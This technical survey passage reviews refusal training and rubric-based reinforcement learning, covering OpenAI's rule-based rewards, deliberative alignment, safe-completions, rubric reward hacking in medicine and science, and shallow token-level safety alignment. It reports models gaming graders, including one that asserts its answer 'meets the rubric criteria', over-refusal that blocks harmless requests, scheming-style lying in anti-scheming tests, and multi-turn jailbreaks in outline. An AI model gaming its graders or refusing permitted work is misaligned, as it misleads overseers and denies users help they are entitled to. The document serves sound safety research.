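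Networks with these guarantees still have low accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares several of them on CIFAR-10. The best at an ℓ2 limit of 108/255 could certify correct answers for 49.0% of pictures, and it got only 71.6% right with no attack. That limit is small, since an attacker who spreads the change evenly over the picture can move each pixel value by only about 2 out of 255. The LipNeXt network does better than earlier ones on almost every other measure, and it has been scaled to billions of parameters.

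A certificate proves that no change within its limit can fool the classifier, whereas failed PGD attacks are only good evidence of this. But rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixel values by far more than 2, so a certificate of this kind doesn't cover rotation. The problem is harder for developers who apply adversarial training to refusals, because nobody can define a limit that contains every rewording of a harmful request.

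## OpenAI's rule-based rewards for refusals

Developers can describe how they want a model to answer a harmful request, even though they can't list every rewording of it. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI broke a good refusal into small yes-or-no statements and used the scores on those statements as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their experiment is therefore the most direct test of training a model against the components of a good refusal.

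### From a written policy to a reward

OpenAI's example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each kind of request one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for people who talk about harming themselves, acknowledges how the person feels and declines to give methods. The third type, compliance, is for harmless requests, including ones that only look dangerous, such as classifying a hateful sentence.

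Mu and colleagues wrote 21 propositions, which are statements about an answer, such as that it "contains a short apology", is judgmental, or complies with at least part of the request. Rules then sort answers into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. When a request calls for a hard refusal, the ideal answer contains only a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A refusal that lectures the user is worse, and an answer with the harmful content is worst.

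A language model grader reads the request and the answer and judges whether each proposition is true. The probability it gives to "yes" is called a feature. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives five more features, one for each class. Hard refusals use 15 propositions and so have 20 features, soft refusals have 23, and compliance has 18. Mu and colleagues chose a grader with no refusal training because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

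The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

Here R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is a feature and w_i is its weight. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a harmful request, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one harmful answer. They then minimized a hinge loss, averaged over pairs in which answer a should rank above answer b:

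$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\bigr).$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) the helpfulness model scores bomb-making instructions at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 0.5. If the rules add 1 to the refusal and subtract 1 from the instructions, the totals are 1.5 for the refusal and 1.0 for the instructions. The refusal now ranks higher, but the pair still contributes 1 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 to the loss, so fitting keeps adjusting the rules' weights until the refusal leads by a full point. A larger lead doesn't reduce the loss further, so the rules should end up strong enough to outweigh the helpfulness score but not much stronger. This limits the pressure on the model to exploit the grader's mistakes.

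### A weak grader mostly taught refusal

Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions. On these answers, average accuracy across the propositions rose with the grader's size, from 44% for the smallest (worse than a coin flip) to 68%, 75% and 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. The 94% may be slightly too high because they tuned the instructions on the same answers.

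OpenAI also trained models with each of the four graders. Safety was about the same with all four, but over-refusal fell as the grader improved. With the small graders, the reward apparently just encouraged refusal. A developer who measured only safety would have had no sign that the grader was bad.

### Results against human safety labels

The main comparison is between three large models. One had only helpfulness training. Another also learned from human annotators, who followed detailed instructions to rate answers to the safety prompts from 1 to 7. The third used the rule-based reward. Mu and colleagues took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They also took 198 prompts from XSTest that are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

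| Test | Helpfulness only | Human safety labels | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, human evaluation | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Harmless requests not refused, human evaluation | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| Safe answers on WildChat, OpenAI's propositions | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Safe answers on WildChat, Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| XSTest prompts not refused | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

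In the human evaluation, the rule-based model scored less than three points lower on safety than the model trained on human labels, and it answered 12 points more of the harmless requests. The safety score may understate how often it failed on requests that called for a hard refusal. The score's standard error implies that it covers more than 300 answers, but only 70 of the test requests called for a hard refusal. The rule-based model would then have given nine or ten unsafe answers. If all of them were responses to those 70 requests, it failed on about 13% of them, compared with about 30% for the helpfulness-only model and none for the model trained on human labels.

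Mu and colleagues combine safety and non-refusal into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained on human labels. The model without safety training scores 95.8, which is higher than the human-label model that gave no unsafe answers, so the F1 score is a poor guide to which model is safer.

The rules could also correct an overcautious reward model. In a smaller model, adding them to the reward model trained on human labels cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points. Adding them to one trained on outdated safety data cut over-refusal by about 10 points and also made answers safer.

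### The run that refused everything

The model trained on human labels in these comparisons was a second attempt. The first scored perfectly on safety but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set.

Mu and colleagues traced this to the labelled answers. They had told annotators to collect varied answers to each prompt but hadn't said how often a harmless prompt should come with a low-rated refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model trained on this data scored a refusal of a harmless request almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though safety data made up just 1% of its training data. To fix this, the researchers added a low-rated refusal to every harmless prompt and trained again.

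Rule-based rewards avoid this failure because the grader penalizes the model whenever it refuses a harmless prompt. But the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in training still matters. When Mu and colleagues varied it, they found a tradeoff between safety and avoiding over-refusal.

### How independent the tests were

No test prompt appeared in training, but several of the automatic metrics reused the training propositions, converting the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated. If the grader fails to detect some kind of harmful answer, the model isn't penalized for it in training and the test won't catch it either.

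Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, provides a more independent check because it wasn't part of training. Rule-based training reduced unsafe answers on WildChat from 30.7% to 4.0% as measured by OpenAI's propositions, and from 14.3% to 4.8% as measured by Llama Guard. Some of the difference between these improvements may come from differences between the two companies' policies. The human evaluators didn't know which model had written which answer, though they were researchers on the team.

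The paper reports no test against an adaptive adversary. Its appendix shows a single jailbreak, a long role-play that ends in a request for malicious code. The helpfulness-only model answered it, and both safety-trained models refused. Some WildChat prompts may also contain jailbreaks, but users wrote them for ChatGPT and couldn't adjust them to the models under test. So the results are good evidence that refusals carried over to new requests in the same four areas, but almost no evidence about whether users could evade those refusals.

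### Components for style and components for content

Only three of the 15 propositions for hard refusals concern what the answer discloses: disallowed content, full compliance and partial compliance. One is that the model says it can't help. The other 11 are about manner or coherence, such as apologizing, moralizing, insulting the user or adding anything beyond a brief refusal, and a model can satisfy nearly all of them with one stock sentence.

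OpenAI wanted the stock sentence, so that isn't a flaw in itself. The decision about when to use it has to generalize, and no proposition describes that decision. An automatic labeller sorts the training prompts into response types beforehand, and the model has to infer the boundary between those types from the rewards its answers earn.

Some of the runs on a smaller model show that answers can be safe even when refusals lack the ideal style. (The appendix appears to have swapped its safety and over-refusal columns, since the numbers fit the paper's discussion only if the two are switched.) After imitating ideal answers, the model gave a hard refusal in the ideal style 56% of the time, and about 90% of its answers were safe. Mu and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone. The style figure fell to 0%, while safety stayed at 89%. When they set the reward weights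 by hand at a low level instead of fitting them, 96% of answers were safe but only 3% of hard refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying those weights by ten raised the style figure to 68% and safety to 99%, but the model also refused about 12% of harmless requests, compared with 6% under the fitted weights.

A score for well-formed refusals would therefore have made the model that stayed safe look unsafe. The opposite mistake, judging a model safer when it isn't, is more dangerous, and it could happen if the score rose only because refusals became more polite.

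Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks where quality is more subjective, such as essay writing. Researchers have since found that models game longer rubrics in medicine and science.

### Deliberative alignment

Rule-based rewards train a model without showing it the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives the model the relevant policy text, collects its reasoning and answers, and filters them with a reward model that is also given the policy. Next, it trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the policy text, so the model has to recall the policy. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning with rewards from the same reward model.

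In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for payment methods that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, recognizes that the user wants help with wrongdoing, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted the StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models while also refusing fewer harmless XSTest prompts. It also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but the announcement gives no figures for this. The comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in the test came from people attacking models without deliberative alignment. A test of adaptive adversaries would need attacks aimed at o1's reasoning.

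Researchers have since tried the method on misconduct by AI agents, which is at best indirect evidence about refusals. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* used it to train two OpenAI models not to lie, falsify work or hide rule-breaking. In 26 tests unlike the training tasks, such behaviour fell a lot but didn't disappear. Part of the drop was probably due to the models' awareness that they were being tested. Further capability training removed some of the benefit. Anthropic tried a version of the imitation stage alone on two open models. Misaligned behaviour fell from 54% to 14% in one but only from 68% to 48% in the other, and teaching the models the principles first worked much better.

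### Safe-completions

Refusal training had left o3, another of OpenAI's reasoning models, with refusals that depended heavily on a request's tone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance, both asking for the same technical details. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the blunter one.

Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. One grader scores its safety s from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for safe alternatives and well-explained refusals. The reward is their product:

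$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Safe-completions gives an empty answer little reward because it helps nobody. This addresses a weakness of using StrongREJECT as a training target, where an empty answer scores as well as a refusal. But multiplying s by h can reward a small policy violation more than a refusal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a refusal with useful alternatives gets s = 1 and h = 0.5, for a reward of 0.5, while a detailed answer that slightly breaks the policy gets s = 0.7 and h = 0.9, for a reward of 0.63. Whether training pushes a model towards such answers depends on how much the safety grader lowers s for small violations.

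OpenAI compared the two methods on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In an experiment where only the safety training differed, safe-completions made answers to dual-use requests safer. Safety on openly malicious requests was about the same overall, with a small decline on requests for help with illegal acts. GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe-completions, beat o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but these models differed in many other ways.

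The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Ratings from outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy fit the general pattern. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

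OpenAI intended failures to be milder, but a shallow patch that only made answers less specific would also produce milder failures. The paper's main experiments don't test whether the missing details come back when someone keeps asking.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation, tested a later GPT-5 model under attack. It found GPT-5.2 the most robust of the language models tested, with a worst-case safety score of 82%, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4%. Fixed jailbreak templates often failed, but attacks that broke a harmful goal into steps over several turns were much more successful.

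### Component scores in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI now reports several components separately in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) divides its biology tests by severity and lists over-refusal next to them:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answers | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
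| Dual-use: safe answers | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Benign: not refused | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

The plain average of the three rows rises from 87% to 95% across these models, although both safety rows get worse.

The card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at resisting attackers who change strategy during a conversation. OpenAI cautions that when attackers get many attempts, both the model and the grader have to withstand every one. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had unusual access to the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. These work on many different requests without being redesigned.

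OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest to a held-out test of robust refusal. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. A separate test used adaptive attackers that were also held out and, according to OpenAI, quite different from those in training. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if every attack fails. Astra did better than earlier models. It also refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer judgmental caveats.

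In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap may overstate the progress, because at least the fixed prompts in the system card came from attackers instructed to break earlier models. OpenAI credits the improvement to new robustness training, which included jailbreaks written by attacker models. The results are evidence that refusals can generalize to new attackers, but not that component rewards would have achieved this without training on those jailbreaks.

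## Rubric-based reinforcement learning in medicine and science

The best measurements of metric gaming come from models trained to answer medical and scientific questions. These experiments measure the quality of answers, not refusals. The questions are harmless, such as what to do about a baby's fever, and nobody tries to jailbreak the model, so the results are not evidence about evasion. However, the models learn to exploit a grader's mistakes and the gaps in a list of criteria, and the same may happen in refusal training, which can use the same kind of grader and list. The problem may be milder for refusals, because a refusal is usually a sentence or two and easier to check, while a medical answer can run to thousands of characters, with many places to earn undeserved credit.

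### Weighted criteria as a reward

Each training question has its own rubric, in which every criterion k has a weight w. A grader decides whether the answer meets the criterion (g = 1) or not (g = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An answer that meets criteria worth 7 out of 10 points gets a reward of 0.7. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same question. Wrongly crediting a single criterion can therefore make the model learn to repeat a below-average answer.

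Most of the experiments use small open models, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports that describe rubric-like criteria in the training of two large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.

### What a model learns from a weak grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive to run. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and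 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

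By the end of medical training with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member considered met. The true share of errors may be higher, since a credited criterion counted as an error only if every panel member rejected it.

The share of wrongly credited criteria can rise without gaming, because once a model has made the easy improvements, more of its new credit comes from borderline decisions by the grader. But that should have produced some rise with the strong grader too, and there was none. On HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians, the score of the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, but models with 14 and 32 billion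 parameters showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria.

They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the grader had made:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the grader accepted an answer that had only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated, often because it could be inferred from the context.
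- In 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A stronger grader therefore leaves fewer errors for a model to exploit, but they are of the same kinds. The first kind looks the most dangerous in refusal training, because a grader checking that an answer "declines and gives no instructions" might credit an answer that declines but still gives instructions.

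Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether graders withhold credit when required content is missing. They took 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a criterion and had a language model delete everything the criterion required, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the models gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content lowered the rate of credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing the generic statements did.

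In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to claim that its answers were good. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it described its answer as factual, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave the answer a perfect 1.000. At that point in training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for such language. When the same grader rescored the flagged answers with an instruction not to credit bare claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

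This model first learned to imitate answers that a larger model wrote while seeing the rubric, which may be how it learned to talk about the rubric. Wang and colleagues had another model write its own answers without seeing the rubric, while the larger model corrected its choice of each next word. After this second model went through reinforcement learning with the same rubrics and grader, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and rescoring lowered its average only from 0.894 to 0.889. How much a model games a metric can therefore depend heavily on what it learned before it was trained against that metric.

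### An accurate grader and an incomplete rubric

A perfect grader would stop the model from earning credit for criteria it hasn't met, but it wouldn't help with anything the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader against those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

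Ratings of individual qualities, on a scale from 1 to 7, explain much of the reversal. The trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 2.91 on conciseness, 1.10 on relevance and 0.85 on factual correctness.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the mix of criteria in the rubrics. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for avoiding something, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention but can't list every way an answer might mislead or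 ramble.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric. A stronger grader also reduced the problem here but didn't solve it. In medicine, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found a similar pattern in general chat. As the total rubric score rose, the score on criteria for conciseness steadily fell. These criteria had little weight, and the model padded its answers with redundant or irrelevant points that happened to match more heavily weighted criteria.

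A harm metric such as StrongREJECT has the opposite imbalance, so the easiest way for a model to improve its score is to say less, either by answering vaguely or by refusing too much. Shan and Shao include refusing valid requests to maximize a safety criterion in their list of known types of gaming. A developer who looked only for the long, padded answers seen in medicine would miss this behavior.

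### Rubrics that penalize an honest refusal

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying refusals in *ImpossibleRubrics*. They built 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so answering honestly requires declining to give that conclusion. For each task, a language model wrote a rubric, a second model wrote an answer designed to score well on it, and a third graded that answer alongside an honest one. A fourth step checked whether the high-scoring answer made claims the evidence ruled out.

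One task required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. One of the generated rubric's seven criteria gave full marks for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. Two others, worth 30 of the 100 points, required a single number and no hedging. The unsupported answer of 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

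Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. The dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 especially hard tasks, the lowest rate for any model was 36%, but rubrics written to follow the limits of the evidence had this problem on none of them. So most of the failures come from the rubrics rather than the tasks. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on which checker decides whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 answers, three checkers gave failure rates of 33%, 76% and 67%.

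Nobody trained a model on these rubrics, but training would push a model towards the answers that score highest. A rubric for general helpfulness could weaken refusals in the same way if it rewards direct, complete answers to requests that the model should decline.

### Adding criteria up or requiring them together

Even a rubric that includes the right criterion can reward the wrong answer. For example, a hypothetical rubric might give 4 points for containing no usable instructions and 2 points each for an apology, a respectful tone and an offer of other help. A polite answer with working instructions for a bomb would score 6/10, while a curt refusal would score 4/10. Reinforcement learning would favour the bomb instructions, even if the grader made no mistakes.

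*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes putting criteria into groups and giving credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it. With W for the total weight of a group, the reward becomes

$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{groups } j} W_j \prod_{k \in j} g_k}{\sum_{\text{groups } j} W_j}.$$

If all four criteria form one group, the polite harmful answer drops to 0, but so does the curt refusal. If the three courtesy criteria form a group of their own, nothing changes, and the harmful answer still wins by 0.6 to 0.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore adds a failure clause to each group, which is a condition that makes the whole group fail. In the invented rubric, the courtesy group could fail whenever the answer contains usable instructions:

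| Answer | Criteria added up | All four required together | Courtesy fails if the answer has usable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, with instructions | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Polite refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last column ranks the three answers correctly. Raising the weight of "no usable instructions" above 6 would also rank them correctly, and OpenAI fitted the weights of its rule-based rewards for much the same reason. Choosing weights gets harder when a rubric has dozens of criteria and their importance depends on the case.

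The paper tested these ideas on medical questions, using a model with 4 billion parameters and two scores from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states clearly that a patient needs emergency care. A language model graded both.

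| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Added up, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

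Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The model trained on the sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The model trained on rewritten groups answered with 5,300 characters and met both.

Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way the scores are combined matters. But strict grouping did no better than letting the grader read the whole list and give one overall score. Under both rewards, no criterion earns points on its own. In this experiment, detailed criteria were more useful as instructions to the grader than as separate sources of reward for the model.

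Every trained model in the table still scores far below the untrained one on appropriateness. The paper attributes this to scores still being summed across groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version with all the criteria in a single group reached only 36.9. The criteria themselves may still favour long answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues would expect. The results also varied by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little, and in writing, training on the plain sum improved appropriateness.

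One of the paper's tests, which needs no training, measured how the additive reward changed when the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases were edited. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could check a refusal rubric the same way, by adding usable instructions to a good refusal and measuring how far the score drops.

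### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by changing which part of it counts. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics in the usual way, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also scored the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. This divergence is much like the over-optimization curve for reward models.

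Rubric dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. GRPO compares only answers scored on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only some of the time, whereas an answer that is better in many ways still scores well under almost any selection of criteria.

Dropout raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and up to 7 points on ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions. But most of the decline remained. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. In the medical test, removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, presumably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

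Dropout hardly changed the peak score on HealthBench-Hard, which was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout. On ResearchQA, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about ten points above the average late in training with 50% dropout. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, just as early stopping rivalled newer methods in the adversarial training of image classifiers.

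The training score doesn't show when to stop training, and running a strong judge throughout is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers when given the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

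Xia and colleagues confirmed the benefit of dropout in separate experiments with a different grader, where it raised late-training scores on four benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Their own method sorts the criteria into areas, such as factual reliability and communication style, and gives each area equal influence when comparing answers. The method raised the same scores by 1.9 to 9.0 points. It clearly beat dropout in chat and science, where a few areas held most of the weight, and roughly matched it in medicine, where the weights were already more even.

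### Repairing the rubric before or during training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric and close them before training, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Rubric Armor*. An attacker model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the answer is bad. A repair model then revises the rubric until the answer loses points. This cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the only criterion was naming the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks until the repair model added a check.

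Accuracy, measured as how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, rose from 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics to 77.1% for repaired ones. It reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing a bad answer. Models trained on the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics, and they kept their lead when the tests corrected for length. On a set of safety questions, the repair raised accuracy only from 89.9% to 91.6%, but there was less room for improvement.

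Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training. After each stage, their method collects the model's answers, shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the model fails most often, and clarifies wording it has learned to exploit. For example, an answer can meet the criterion "considers the patient's location" by remarking that guidelines vary by region, so the revised version requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on held-out cases. The grader also scores whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, and the lowest score counts.

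Compared with training with a fixed grader, the method improved accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, but by only about 3 points on HealthBench-Hard. The method changes several things at once, including adding a reward for answers that let another model work out specific facts. That reward may account for much of the PubMedQA gain, so it's unclear from the results how much the rubric revisions contributed.

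The two methods use different models and tests, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Repairing the rubric before training gives developers a fixed version they can inspect, but the attacker has to guess which exploits will appear later. Repairing it during training responds to exploits that have already appeared, much as Hotmail's daily labels let its filter respond to new spam. But the rubric could drift towards whatever the model already does, so Fan and Yoon require revisions to preserve its original meaning. Using both methods seems sensible, because training can't reinforce a gap that has already been closed.

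### Whether more criteria make gaming harder

When a rubric's criteria are added up, a longer rubric can be easier to game. Three more courtesy criteria worth 2 points each would raise the total in the invented refusal rubric from 10 to 16. The polite answer with bomb instructions would then score 12/16 = 0.75, up from 0.6, and the curt refusal would score 4/16 = 0.25, down from 0.4.

Redundant criteria cause another problem. *Rubric Dropout* points out that if three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them usually still earns reward. Removing such criteria as a block further improved results in both medicine and science.

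Requiring an answer to meet all the criteria together makes each extra one count, but it also makes success rarer. If an answer has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria independently, it meets all ten only about 11% of the time. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, when all the criteria formed one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared had identical rewards, so those sets provided no training signal.

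Some developers limit the length of their rubrics. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have a model search for evidence about each question and turn it into criteria, but they cap the number of criteria because very large sets add redundancy and noise.

The repairs in *Rubric Armor* improved accuracy while barely changing the number of criteria. On one of the benchmarks, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric. A new criterion is worth adding if it can be used to identify a bad answer that would pass the existing ones.

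## Refusals that depend on the first few words of the answer

Rubrics and harm metrics score a finished answer, but a language model writes that answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes the request x and the tokens written so far, and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the answer, and the model repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product:

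$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the first few words strongly influence the rest. The model is likely to continue refusing after "I cannot" and to start answering after a cheerful agreement to help.

### What safety training changed

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024) with the base versions, which have had no safety training. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

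The two base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made the answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Neither model had been trained to refuse, but in their training text, people who begin this way don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore get nearly all of its effect on such a test by changing only the first few words of the answer.

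To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues measured the per-token KL divergence. This is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Gao and colleagues used for reward models, calculated separately at each position k in the answer:

$$D_k = \sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the base model starts with a refusal 10% of the time and the chat model 99% of the time. If we count everything else as one alternative, the divergence is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.2. If the base model later gives a word a 50% probability and the chat model gives it 55%, the divergence at that position is only 0.005.

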